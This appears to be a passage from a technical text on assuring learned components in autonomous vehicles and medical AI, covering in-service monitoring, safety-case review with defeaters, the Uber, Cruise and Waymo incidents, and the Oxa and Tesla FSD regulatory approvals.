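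This threshold is slow to detect a smaller increase in the miss rate. If the rate is only twice the limit, the shuttle reaches four misses in 9% of weeks. The engineers could add a second threshold of 18 misses in 13 weeks. A detector at the limit would reach it about 3% of the time, and one with twice that miss rate about 82% of the time.

The shuttle can count these misses only because its map shows where the signs are. It cannot count missed temporary signs, so someone has to review video from roadworks. Herd and Heinemann also describe work by Daniel Ratiu and colleagues on indicators that check other indicators. For example, if the log shows 900 approaches in a week instead of 1,680, a count of zero misses is less reassuring.

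Accidents and system failures are lagging indicators, because they appear after something has gone wrong. Leading indicators, such as a rise in low-confidence detections, can give earlier warning. Paterson and colleagues add that engineers must also watch for changes that make the requirements out of date. If the council raises the speed limit on the route, the detector may still meet its old requirement but report signs too late.

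### Updating confidence during operation

In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, in which the argument is regularly updated with operating data. Engineers identify where the argument is uncertain, monitor those points in service, analyse the results and respond by changing the system or the argument. Denney and Pai later used counts from operation to revise probabilities throughout a system's safety design.

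Herd and Heinemann's 2026 method updates confidence in one claim at a time. They demonstrated it in simulation with the traffic-cone detector described earlier. A monitor processes ten video frames at a time and counts a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half the cones. It converts the counts into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, then combines these with the claim's existing values.

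Suppose belief in the claim starts at 0.80, with disbelief at 0.04 and uncertainty at 0.16. Ten frames without a violation raise belief to 0.89. If three of the ten frames contain violations instead, adding the new evidence lowers belief to 0.76. The method then applies a penalty that moves more belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from those ten frames, which is 0.25 here. If the penalty moves 25% of the belief, 0.57 remains. Belief then rises back above 0.80 after three sets of ten frames without a violation.

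The penalty makes the method respond quickly to danger, but its recovery time depends heavily on the number of earlier frames. After an hour of good frames, at ten a second, belief is close to 1. The same three bad frames would reduce it to about 0.75, and returning to 0.80 would take about 15 minutes because each new frame has little weight compared with the hour of earlier ones.

The choice of threshold matters even more. In the original tests, the detector missed about 4% of cones. If it began to miss 40% in every frame, no frame would cross the 50% threshold, so each set of ten frames would increase confidence in the claim.

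The method also assumes that each set of frames is independent, although a parked lorry can hide the same cones for several seconds. Herd and Heinemann plan to relax this assumption. Their simulation also gave the monitor the position of every cone. A vehicle on the road would need another source for those positions, such as the shuttle's map. For now, the method is more useful for deciding when engineers should investigate than for calculating how safe a vehicle is.

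Herd and Heinemann suggest that a fleet operator might add human oversight when disbelief crosses a limit, and that developers might collect new training data. To avoid switching back and forth, they could act only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set time.

### What to retest after an update

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against presuming that evidence from one configuration is still valid after a material change. Strictly speaking, when engineers retrain a detector, its test count returns to zero. They can keep evidence that does not depend on what changed, so they need a record of which claims rely on which parts of the system.

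| Change | Evidence to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Verification in every condition, any proofs, failures shared with the map, tests of the whole shuttle |
| New camera | Image comparisons, verification with the new camera's images, thresholds for monitors |
| New computer or library | Approach-by-approach comparison, timing |
| Longer route or hours | Hazard analysis, data and tests for the new conditions |
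| New procedure for remote operators | Trials with the operators, response times, accuracy of their answers |

For instance, a brake test remains valid after retraining if the brakes and their controller are the same. The last two rows need as much care as the others, even though the software may not have changed.

### Changes the US medical regulator approves in advance

Retrained medical software would normally need another review if the change could significantly affect safety. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain changes before the company makes them, through a predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with its application for the device. FDA guidance from 2024 describes three parts:

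- A description of the specific changes the company intends to make.
- A protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

Suppose the maker of a prostate cancer detection tool wants it to work with a new brand of slide scanner. The plan could state how many slides from the new scanner the company will collect, which hospitals they will come from, and how many cancers the retrained model may miss. The company can release the model under the plan, without a new application, only if it passes. The plan also could not allow the tool to diagnose patients without a pathologist, because that would change the device's intended use.

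This arrangement works only if the tests remain demanding. Suppose a company develops ten versions, each exactly at the permitted miss rate, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the company tests each one on new data, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass by luck. A good plan would therefore limit attempts or make the test stricter after each failure, and it would require the company to record failed versions.

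### Hazards that appeared in the hospital

Paige Prostate already had regulatory approval when the English hospitals introduced it. Jia and colleagues mapped how one hospital would use it, from biopsy to diagnosis, searched each step for hazards, and found eight. The developer's hazard log had covered four of them only with a general entry about wrong measurement or grading of cancer.

Three of the four hazards concern a coloured map that shows the pathologist where the suspicious tissue is. The map may mark too little tissue, too much, or only healthy tissue. The version approved in Europe had this map, but the one approved in the US did not. The fourth hazard, that the tool's grade may differ from the pathologist's, arose because the hospital used the detection and grading modules together. Jia and colleagues call the hazards new, but in their comparison they describe them as more precise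 versions of the general entry. The failed assumption was that such a general entry was detailed enough to control the risk in a hospital.

The hospital also introduced a new risk by removing patients' identities before sending slides to the tool, because a result could then return to the wrong patient. Its technical staff addressed this by creating a separate link to the results for each patient.

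In an earlier study, the tool correctly reported cancer on a slide but pointed to a healthy area, and a pathologist who had correctly identified the cancer changed the diagnosis to benign. An indicator that counted correct reports that pointed to the wrong location could have revealed this problem before the hospitals began using the tool.

Jia and colleagues list an extra laboratory stain, immunohistochemistry, among the controls against missed cancers, but this safeguard may now need reassessing. Browning and colleagues found that pathologists needed the stain in significantly fewer cases at all three hospitals when they used the tool. This may mean fewer unnecessary tests, but it also means one less frequent check on the tool's mistakes. In that stage, the tool was judged against the final report from a pathologist who could see its answers, so a cancer that both missed would not count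 as an error. The hospitals could look for such cancers by having a second pathologist review a random sample of cases reported as benign, without using the tool.

### The Uber crash in 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then travelling at about 70 km/h and was roughly 110 metres away, far enough to stop.

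Uber's software classified the pedestrian in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software finally detected the danger, it delayed braking by a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

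Uber's safety argument for these tests therefore depended on the assumption that the person behind the wheel would watch the road and take over. But she had been looking at her phone, and Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier.

The cars had cameras facing the driver, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings. The driver had looked away from the road for roughly a third of the journey. If Uber had checked a few minutes of video from each shift and set a limit on the time drivers spent looking away, it could have discovered that its main safeguard was unreliable. It could also have found the software fault by replaying recorded drives and looking for objects whose classification kept changing.

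### The Cruise crash in 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. When it tried to pull over, it dragged her about 6 metres, reaching 12 km/h.

Engineers who investigated for Cruise found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. It had also lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were in view of a camera. After a minor side collision, moving out of traffic would have been reasonable. The claim that pulling over after a collision reduces the risk failed because it depended on the software correctly identifying what the car had hit and where.

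Cruise could have tested this assumption by comparing the software's record of every collision, however slight, with the video. Each wrong location or missing object in the record would have counted against the claim, even if nobody was hurt. Cruise could also have used a dummy to test what the car did with a person underneath it. It later recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that the cars would stay still after certain collisions.

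### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past such buses. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October, citing media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

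The failed claim was that a taxi would stay stopped until the bus had finished. Waymo's later filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), lists 12 related citations, the earliest from 25 September, three weeks before the investigation. There were no collisions, so crash statistics could not have revealed the problem. Waymo could have found it by searching its recordings for taxis that moved off while a bus's stop arm was still out.

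Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. By then, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations and asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, Topka asked on the regulator's behalf whether Waymo had done so (email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the evidence on 2 December, including how often human drivers pass school buses, and decided on a recall. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its recent corrections were sufficient and refused to suspend service.

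The violations continued. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district had counted 24 by 20 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one on 12 January. The taxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms.

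In this case, the software had recognised that it might have to wait, but the assumption that a person would give the right answer failed. Waymo could have monitored that assumption by checking a sample of remote answers against the video. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so a claim that the taxis are no worse than human drivers could be true even if the taxis regularly break this law. The school district was asking about a different claim, that the taxis stop for its buses.

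On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the defect in 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

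That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation is cited only if someone notices it. The number of stopped buses the taxis met would be more informative than the number of months. By the rule of three, 300 independent encounters without a violation would show that the taxis pass fewer than one stopped bus in 100, and 3,000 would show fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo could count these encounters from its recordings and report them to the regulator with the citations.

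## Reviewing the argument and deciding on approval

Once the shuttle's engineers have written their safety case, someone who did not write it has to decide whether passengers may board. The reviewer cannot repeat years of work, so they have to find the points where a mistake would invalidate the argument and check how the engineers dealt with them.

### Looking for reasons to doubt each claim

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument might be wrong. In their argument templates for Dstl, Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a recording in which the shuttle's detector misses a sign in low sun. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. For example, if the people who labelled the verification images saved time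 by starting from the boxes that the detector had drawn, they might have overlooked the same signs as the detector. The test could then count no misses even if the detector had missed some signs.

Reviewers can look for defeaters by checking common sources of doubt, such as hazards the analysis left out or tests that covered too little. They can also write a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops to find defeaters, with staff from the Ministry of Defence and outside experts from the United States and Germany. Outsiders are useful because they have less reason to defend the argument.

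For the shuttle, the list might begin like this:

| Claim | Defeater | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most one sign in 2,000 | The labels came from the detector's own boxes | A second team searches the full images again |
| The map catches 99% of missed signs | Temporary signs are absent from the map | The operator suspends the service during roadworks |
| A remote operator answers within 30 seconds | A quick answer may be wrong | Engineers compare a sample of answers with video |
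| The tests covered the conditions that matter | A condition may occur that nobody thought of | The doubt remains, and the safety case records it |

A response can raise new doubts. The second team may also overlook small signs, so the reviewer has to ask how well it searched. When a doubt has no full answer, the safety case should record who decided to accept it, why, and which measurement in service would show that the decision was wrong.

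Some claims deserve much more attention than others. In the earlier calculation, the collision rate was the product of four numbers, including the number of signs the shuttle passes per hour and the fraction of missed signs that the map fails to catch. Passing 21 signs an hour instead of 20 raises the expected number of collisions by 5%, but the expected number doubles if the map catches 98% of missed signs instead of 99%. A reviewer should therefore spend most of the available time checking the claim about the map.

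### Assurance 2.0 and Waymo's counterarguments

Many safety cases connect a claim to its subclaims without explaining why the subclaims are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, recommend a stricter method that they call Assurance 2.0. It builds arguments from five kinds of step:

- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as daylight and dusk.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent.
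- Concretion gives a vague claim a precise meaning.
- Calculation or proof derives the claim from other facts.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to evidence.

Each step needs a side claim to justify it. Suppose the engineers tested the original detector, but the shuttle uses the compressed one. This step in their argument is a substitution, and its side claim is that the two detectors are equivalent for this purpose. The side claim was false in the earlier example, because the compressed detector missed five times as many signs in dull light. Without the rule, the engineers might never have written the side claim down, and a reviewer could easily have overlooked it.

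The method aims for an "indefeasible" argument, meaning that reviewers have searched for defeaters so thoroughly that they do not expect new information to change the decision. They can never prove that they have reached this point, because there may be a defeater that nobody imagined. But the aim gives them a reason to keep looking after they have found enough support for the claim.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The faults were in the requirements themselves. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the developers had not dealt with the danger that one faulty sensor could trigger the software that pushed the nose down. The shuttle's reviewer should therefore ask early on whether the requirements cover a worker holding up a stop sign. The reviewer still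 cannot neglect verification, because aviation's good record there does not carry over to learned components.

Waymo has its safety-case writers state counterarguments alongside their arguments. For the shuttle, the writers might note beside their test results that all the recordings came from one summer. These counterarguments give a reviewer a useful start, but writers tend to choose objections they can answer, so the reviewer still needs their own list.

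### Evidence that shares a flaw

A second good result may add little to the first if the two are not independent. Suppose the reviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the detector meets its limit. A verification test and a series of supervised drives each have a 90% chance of a good result if the detector meets the limit and a 10% chance if it does not. One good result raises the reviewer's confidence to 90%. If the two results are independent, a second good result raises it to almost 99%.

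Now suppose the engineers used the same map to find the signs for both counts. Both counts then leave out any sign that isn't on the map, so a detector that misses such signs still does well on both. In the extreme case, the second result always matches the first, so confidence stays at 90%, and the remaining doubt is about eight times as large as the reviewer would think. To catch this, the reviewer can trace each result back to its data, labels, software and staff, and look for anything the results share.

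The same arithmetic shows which evidence hardly matters. A signed record of a design review is almost as likely to exist for a dangerous system as for a safe one. If the chances are 95% for a dangerous system and 99% for a safe one, the record raises the reviewer's confidence that the system is safe from 50% to 51%. Assurance 2.0 asks reviewers to make this comparison because people who already believe a claim often count anything consistent with it as support.

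### How the Nimrod safety case assumed its conclusion

In 2006, a Nimrod aircraft caught fire soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005 for a Ministry of Defence project team, with the research company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

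Haddon-Cave found that those involved believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

People thought the aircraft was safe, so they neglected its hazards, and because they neglected the hazards they found no reason to doubt that it was safe. The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Engineers added equipment to the duct system and permanent air-to-air refuelling years after the first Nimrods entered service, so part of the record came from aircraft without the same danger. And 30 years without a catastrophic fire can only put an upper limit on how often such fires occur.

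The shuttle's engineers would make the same mistake if they closed the hazard of missed temporary signs because the shuttle had run under supervision for a year without an accident. The attendant might have braked each time it missed a sign, or the shuttle might have met no roadworks. A reviewer should reopen any hazard that the engineers closed by citing the system's general record.

The project can also test its reviewers by planting errors in a copy of the safety case. Suppose a manager plants ten errors, and the reviewers find six of them along with 12 real ones. If the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones, there are probably about 20 real errors, including eight the reviewers missed. Reviewers who find none of the planted errors give the project little reason for confidence, however independent they are.

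### Putting a number on confidence

Researchers disagree about whether reviewers should express their confidence in a whole argument as a number. The case for doing so is that a failure rate means little without one. Suppose a reviewer is 95% sure that the detector misses at most one sign in 2,000, and knows nothing about the other 5%. In the worst case, the detector would then miss every sign. The expected miss rate is

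0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.0005,

or about 5%, which is 100 times the limit. That worst case is absurd, because a short drive would expose it. But even if the reviewer knows for certain that the detector misses no more than one sign in 100, the expected rate could still be about one in 1,000, twice the limit. To reduce it, the engineers must either reduce the 5% or show that the detector would still be fairly good if the main claim were false. An overall verdict of "adequate" would hide this choice.

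The hard part is combining the numbers. Suppose the top claim needs ten subclaims, and the reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. It falls to 50% if at most one can be false, and rises to 95% if they are either all true or all false. Reviewers rarely know which of these cases is closest to the truth. Writers can also change the result by splitting or merging claims, without collecting any new evidence.

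Graydon and Holloway, of NASA, examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in 2017 and showed that each could give implausible results. Bloomfield and colleagues leave room in their templates for a calculation that uses the doubts from defeaters to reduce the confidence that comes from statistics, but they call this calculation "very much a research topic". In many cases, they expect reviewers to deal with each defeater until it no longer seems significant, and then to describe their confidence in words.

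The critics have the better case against using such a number as a pass mark, because it depends so much on choices that nobody can check. A number for one claim is easier to defend, especially when it is based mostly on test counts, and it can show where more work would help. The adjusted recall figure discussed earlier, for example, showed that doubts about the data mattered more than the number of tests.

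### What the standards and regulators ask for

A reviewer also needs to know which rules apply. Several bodies have now written documents for machine learning or automated driving, and they differ mainly in their legal force and in who checks the evidence. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Document | Status | Evidence about the learned component | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023; voluntary | A safety case that covers training data, testing, robustness and changes to the model | An assessor independent of the developers |
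| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024; voluntary | Safety requirements, data, verification, an assurance argument and monitoring in service | The company, or an assessor it hires |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024; guidance only | Suggested properties and methods | Nobody, as it contains no requirements |
| European aviation guidance | Second issue, 2024; proposed rules followed in 2025 | "Learning assurance" for data, training and the installed model | The regulator, EASA |
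| ED-324/ARP6983 | Publication planned for December 2026 | Records of requirements, data, training and implementation | The aviation regulator, if it accepts the standard |
| UN rules for automated driving | Agreed in 2026 | A safety case and tests for the whole driving system | The approval authority, where national law requires approval |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Technical documents on data, development, testing and limitations | A notified body, for listed uses of machine learning |

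UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must address but sets no maximum failure rate. A company could therefore follow it and still choose a limit that the public would reject. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and is used alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO must review within three years.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. In class I, engineers can apply existing safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the component needs and methods for achieving them. In class III, no such methods are known. The collision-avoidance networks that engineers could check against a complete table might belong in class I. The stop-sign detector would probably be in class II, but someone has to justify that classification, and a developer has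 an interest in avoiding class III.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies applications by the role of the AI. Its 2024 guidance covers level 1, in which AI assists a person, and level 2, in which a person and an AI work as a team, but leaves more autonomous systems for later. Applicants must show that their data represent the operating domain, that the model generalises, and that the installed version still behaves like the trained one. ED-324, which the American body SAE is publishing as ARP6983, is meant to give manufacturers an agreed way to produce this evidence. Its first edition covers models that stop learning before they enter service.

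The UN rules have a broader goal, which the German trade magazine Autohaus summarises in *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos* as being at least as safe as a human. The article describes the demands on the cars' driving skills as limited. Manufacturers must also have a safety management system and report on their vehicles in service. The rules leave the choice of technology open, so they set no separate limit for a component such as a stop-sign detector. A country that lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles can use the same technical requirements without an approval authority checking the safety case first.

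The Machinery Regulation covers vehicles in places such as ports and factories. It is the first version of the EU's machinery rules to cover AI that performs safety functions, according to a notice by the German testing company TÜV SÜD on PresseBox. For some of these uses, the manufacturer must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by an EU member state. Authorities have reason to check this organisation's work because the manufacturer chooses and pays it.

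The regulation's list of these uses refers to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. On a narrow reading, this might exclude a detector whose weights are fixed after training. That would be strange, since most of the difficulties with the shuttle's detector would remain even if nobody retrained it.

### The certification of Oxa's driverless tractor

In December 2026, TÜV SÜD certified a driverless tractor from the British company Oxa under the new regulation, six weeks before the rules take effect. The tractor moves trailers around ports and logistics yards. TÜV SÜD says this is the first machine it has certified in which AI performs safety functions (Browning, 2026, *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*). The assessment covered how the tractor perceives its surroundings and avoids collisions, as well as its cybersecurity.

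Oxa's chief executive, Paul Newman, called the certificate a "world-first for Physical AI". TÜV SÜD's statement is narrower and covers only its own certificates. Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification* (2025) describes an earlier approval, under the old machinery rules, for a driverless tractor of the same kind at a port near Tallinn. TÜV SÜD says the new development is that it has accepted AI in the safety functions themselves.

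Newman says that manufacturers will no longer be able to approve such machinery themselves. From 20 January 2027, a notified body will have to assess it before it can go on sale in Europe. Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026) adds that Oxa takes responsibility as manufacturer for the whole vehicle, including the driving software. This makes sense because the brakes, the speed and any backup also affect whether a missed obstacle causes harm. It also stops a vehicle builder and a software supplier from blaming each other.

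Neither Oxa nor TÜV SÜD has announced a failure rate, a test result or the conditions in which the tractor may operate, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the safety argument depends on the learned component. The announcement would fit a tractor with a conventional laser scanner that stops it near any obstacle, or one that relies on a neural network to recognise people without a backup. The certificate would be much more remarkable in the second case.

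The certificate applies to a specified configuration, and Business Quarter notes that each operator must still assess the risks at its own site. The first tractors are going to a port in Dubai, where the operators will need evidence that the sensors work in heat, dust and strong sunlight. Retraining raises a similar question, which the US medical regulator handles by approving some changes in advance.

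TÜV SÜD's *From Cybersecurity to Risk Assessment* (July 2026) reports considerable uncertainty about how to apply the new rules, including the harmonised standards that manufacturers normally use to show that they comply. When no such standard covers a learned component, more depends on the certifier's judgement, so it would help if certifiers published a summary of their reasoning.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised driving system

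The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes in cities and on motorways, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The approval is provisional and at first applied only in the Netherlands. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that the approval uses an EU procedure for new technology that existing rules do not cover. The technology must be at least as safe as the rules require other vehicles to be.

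RDW gave two main reasons for approving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In a statement quoted in *Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) officially approved in Netherlands* (Juurikas, 2026), it said the system is safer than other driver-assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. RDW also said that using the system correctly contributes to road safety.

A reviewer would notice that the word "correctly" keeps the claim from covering a driver who trusts the car too much and looks away, as happened in the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. The strict monitoring is supposed to prevent this, so the argument needs evidence of how often the monitor fails to detect an inattentive driver and how quickly drivers react when it warns them.

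RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes the evidence in general terms. The regulator checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and its experts reviewed the company's statistical analysis. They compared test vehicles using the system in Europe with recent Teslas without it. RDW also did more than 3,000 hours of its own testing on tracks and public roads. EVwire reports 1.8 million km of European driving data and more than 1,000 test runs.

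A distance of 1.8 million km is short for comparing crash rates. At the German rates given earlier, ordinary drivers would average 6.4 crashes over that distance, and the chance of a death would be below 1%. If vehicles using the system had only three crashes, the difference could easily be luck, since ordinary drivers would have three or fewer about 12% of the time. RDW may have used more frequent events, such as hard braking, but it would then need evidence that these events predict crashes. The comparison could also mislead if the people in the test vehicles were more attentive than ordinary owners.

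Independently of these numbers, the Swedish Transport Administration objects to a function that lets drivers set how far the car may exceed the speed limit. In a letter of 30 April, it asked for the function to be removed and recommended that EU countries vote against approval if it was not. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) quotes the administration's argument that systematic speeding "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits". Officials in Denmark and Estonia replied that the driver is responsible. Sweden's approval agency, which represents the country in the EU committee, was still deciding its position in June.

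This disagreement is about what the system should be allowed to do, so more test driving could not settle it. A car that exceeds the limit as its driver asked is working as designed. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that Tesla later requested a change, and RDW approved cutting the maximum margin from 50% to 10%. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the car may now drive at up to 55 km/h instead of 75. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at that speed it is 21% longer than at the limit, compared with 125% longer before. The change removes most of the extra danger but does not meet Sweden's original demand to remove the function altogether.

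### The dispute over unpublished safety data

RDW has not published the detailed reasoning behind its decision. It told Reuters that doing so would reveal Tesla's commercial secrets. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) reports, based on official emails, that Tesla had pressed for confidentiality since late 2024. Reuters had also reported that Tesla gave European regulators inflated safety figures from the United States. RDW replied that it had not relied on those figures. That reply is consistent with RDW's use of Tesla's European data, but outsiders cannot check how much weight RDW gave to either set of data.

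The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, questioned the approval within a week. *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (ETSC, 2026) notes that some of the system's functions appear to go beyond even the forthcoming UN rules for driver assistance. In June, ETSC told transport ministers that for RDW's claim to hold, the system must improve safety and must not introduce new risks. It said no public evidence was available for either.

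Secrecy prevents other experts from looking for defeaters, though it does not show that RDW was wrong. RDW's staff saw far more than its critics did, and some details of the software may deserve protection. Without revealing how the software works, RDW could still publish the claim it accepted, the distance driven in each condition, the number of crashes and driver interventions, and how it defined them. This information would be especially useful to other countries, which must decide whether to rely on the Dutch review.

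EU approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Stan (2026) reported in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that Germany's transport minister supported approval in October. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), the committee could vote on 15 December on the system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving. If the countries reject it, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months, along with the national approvals based on it.

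Countries that accept the approval also need to know who will watch for problems afterwards. At a meeting on 1 July, a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse reports from other countries. According to ETSC, RDW answered that it would contact the national authorities if something happened in their countries. ETSC wants independent investigators to handle crashes involving these cars as they do aviation accidents, because a fault in one car's software is present in every car that runs the same version.

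### Testing on public roads

Eriksson sees a similar problem in the EU's 2022 rules for vehicles that drive without supervision. Regulators cannot fully inspect how such a vehicle will behave, so the rules restrict where it may operate and require tests of the whole system in chosen scenarios. They also rely on road tests and on monitoring after sale. Eriksson argues that this reliance removes the boundary between testing and deployment, because authorities keep adjusting both the vehicles and the rules while the public shares the road with them.

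Eriksson builds on the sociologist Jenna Burrell's account of why algorithms can be hard to understand. Companies may keep them secret, people may lack the skills to read them, or the way they work may be impossible to explain. He adds that some behaviour emerges only when a vehicle interacts with an open environment. Publishing all of RDW's reasoning on Tesla's system would end the secrecy, but nobody could work out from those documents how the car would behave at every junction.

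Some evidence of safety has to come from public roads, because no practical amount of testing beforehand can show that deaths will be extremely rare. Even ETSC's proposal depends on this, since ETSC wants other countries to wait for meaningful safety evidence from Dutch roads. Dutch drivers, cyclists and pedestrians would therefore face the risk first.

Eriksson is right that approval under these conditions is partly an experiment, and the people exposed to it have not individually agreed to take part. Regulators can still limit the number of vehicles, publish the results, and decide in advance what result would end the approval. For the shuttle, the town could allow one vehicle on one route for three months and require the operator to withdraw it if the detector missed the agreed number of signs.
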